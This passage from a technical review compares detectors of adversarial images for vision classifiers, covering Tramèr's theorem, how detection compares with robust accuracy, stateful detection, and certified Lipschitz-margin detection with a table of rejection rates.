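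The fifth detector did much better, but it still caught only 43–49% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of about 5%, and 22–29% at a rate of 1%. By Tramèr's formula, the CIFAR-10 result implies a robust accuracy of about 30%, well below the 79% that the best classifier in his comparison reached at half the distance. The claimed robustness is therefore plausible, although a stronger attack might lower it.

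The same detector missed about 95% of examples from an L2 attack with a limit of 3.0 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. Image size is a likely reason. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, perturbations within 8/255 have an L2 length of at most 1.74, so the L2 attack could make much larger changes than those the detector was trained on. STL-10 images are 96 pixels on each side, which raises that maximum to 5.2, above the attack's limit of 3.0.

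*A Few Large Shifts* reports a much stronger result. Under an informed attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its detector had a "system" robust accuracy of 93.3–93.6% at a false positive rate of 5%. This accuracy rises to 96–97% at a false positive rate of 50%, so rejected ordinary images evidently don't count as errors here, although they do under Tramèr's definition. Subtracting the 5% of false alarms leaves about 88%, which would imply a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255.

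That is well above Tramèr's 79%, though classifiers may have improved since. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a robust accuracy of 70.69% at 8/255 for a state-of-the-art classifier, which must be at least as accurate at 4/255. Unless its accuracy at 4/255 is far higher, the detector's result would amount to a record in robust classification and needs the same scrutiny as any claimed record.

Other detectors watch a series of queries instead of judging each image separately, so the theorem doesn't cover them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that an informed attack could beat such a detector only by adding a lot of noise. The researchers argue that so much noise defeats the purpose of the attack. Their argument depends on people noticing the noise, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who can prepare the image on a copy of the classifier without sending queries.

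### Detectors with proven guarantees

A guarantee that covers every perturbation within a limit holds whatever the attacker knows. Tramèr also proved the reverse of his theorem, which gives one way to obtain such a guarantee. The detector uses a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it.

Suppose an attacker changes an image of a cat by a distance of ε and the detector accepts the result as a dog. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it, so the point halfway back to the original must be labeled "dog". But that point is also within ε/2 of the original, where a robust classifier labels everything "cat", so the detector can't have accepted the altered image. The drawback is that the detector also rejects ordinary images on which the classifier isn't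 robust.

Existing guarantees fit the two theorems closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had a proven accuracy of 39% for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% for perturbations of up to 8/255. When the limits were doubled, the figures were 33% for classification at 8/255 and 32% for detection at 16/255.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, derive a guarantee from how quickly the network's outputs can change as the image changes. If moving an image by a distance of 1 can move the network's output vector by a distance of at most L, then the gap between any two classes changes by at most √2 · L.

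With L = 1 and perturbations of up to 0.3, the gap can change by at most 0.42. If "cat" led "dog" by 0.20 in the original image, "dog" can lead by at most 0.22 in the altered one. The detector has no access to the original lead, so it rejects every image whose top class leads by less than 0.42. This catches every successful attack within the limit, but it also rejects many ordinary images.

The table shows how often this happens. SortNet is designed to have a known L. The other two networks are ordinary pretrained ones, for which the detector has to estimate L from the area around each image. For these, the guarantee covers only the attacks for which the estimate is high enough.

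| L2 limit | SortNet, CIFAR-10: ordinary images rejected | VGG-16, CIFAR-10: ordinary images rejected | VGG-16: attacks covered by guarantee | ViT-B/16, ImageNet: ordinary images rejected | ViT-B/16: attacks covered by guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.9% | 75.0% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 75.8% | 80.4% | 8.2% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 93.6% | 78.8% | 15.4% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | not reported | not reported | 26.6% | 77.5% |

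The detector caught at least 99% of the attacks tested on all three networks. Zhang and colleagues report that, on SortNet with a limit of 0.1, it rejected 10.5% of ordinary images, while an older rule, which rejects images whose certified radius is below the limit, rejected 22.0%. By their formulas, the two rules should reject the same images, so it isn't clear why the detector rejected fewer.

The detector could reject fewer ordinary images if it gave a weaker guarantee. Half the threshold is enough to protect only the images that the detector accepts when they are unaltered. The top class in each of these images leads by at least half the maximum amount an attack can change the lead, so the attack can't give a wrong class a lead of more than the other half. On SortNet, the threshold for 0.5 would then protect accepted images up to 1.0, and the share of ordinary images rejected would fall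 from 95.0% to 58.5%. An attacker could still alter an image that the detector would have rejected unaltered, and get it accepted with a wrong label.

For the pretrained networks, a defender can't tell during use whether the guarantee covers a particular input, because the condition depends on the original image, which the defender doesn't have. The researchers could check it only because they had made the adversarial examples themselves. When they attacked the detector with knowledge of how it works, no attack on CIFAR-10 both fooled the classifier and escaped detection, and at most 0.9% did on ImageNet. Adversarial training of the VGG-16 network reduced the share of ordinary images rejected at 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%.
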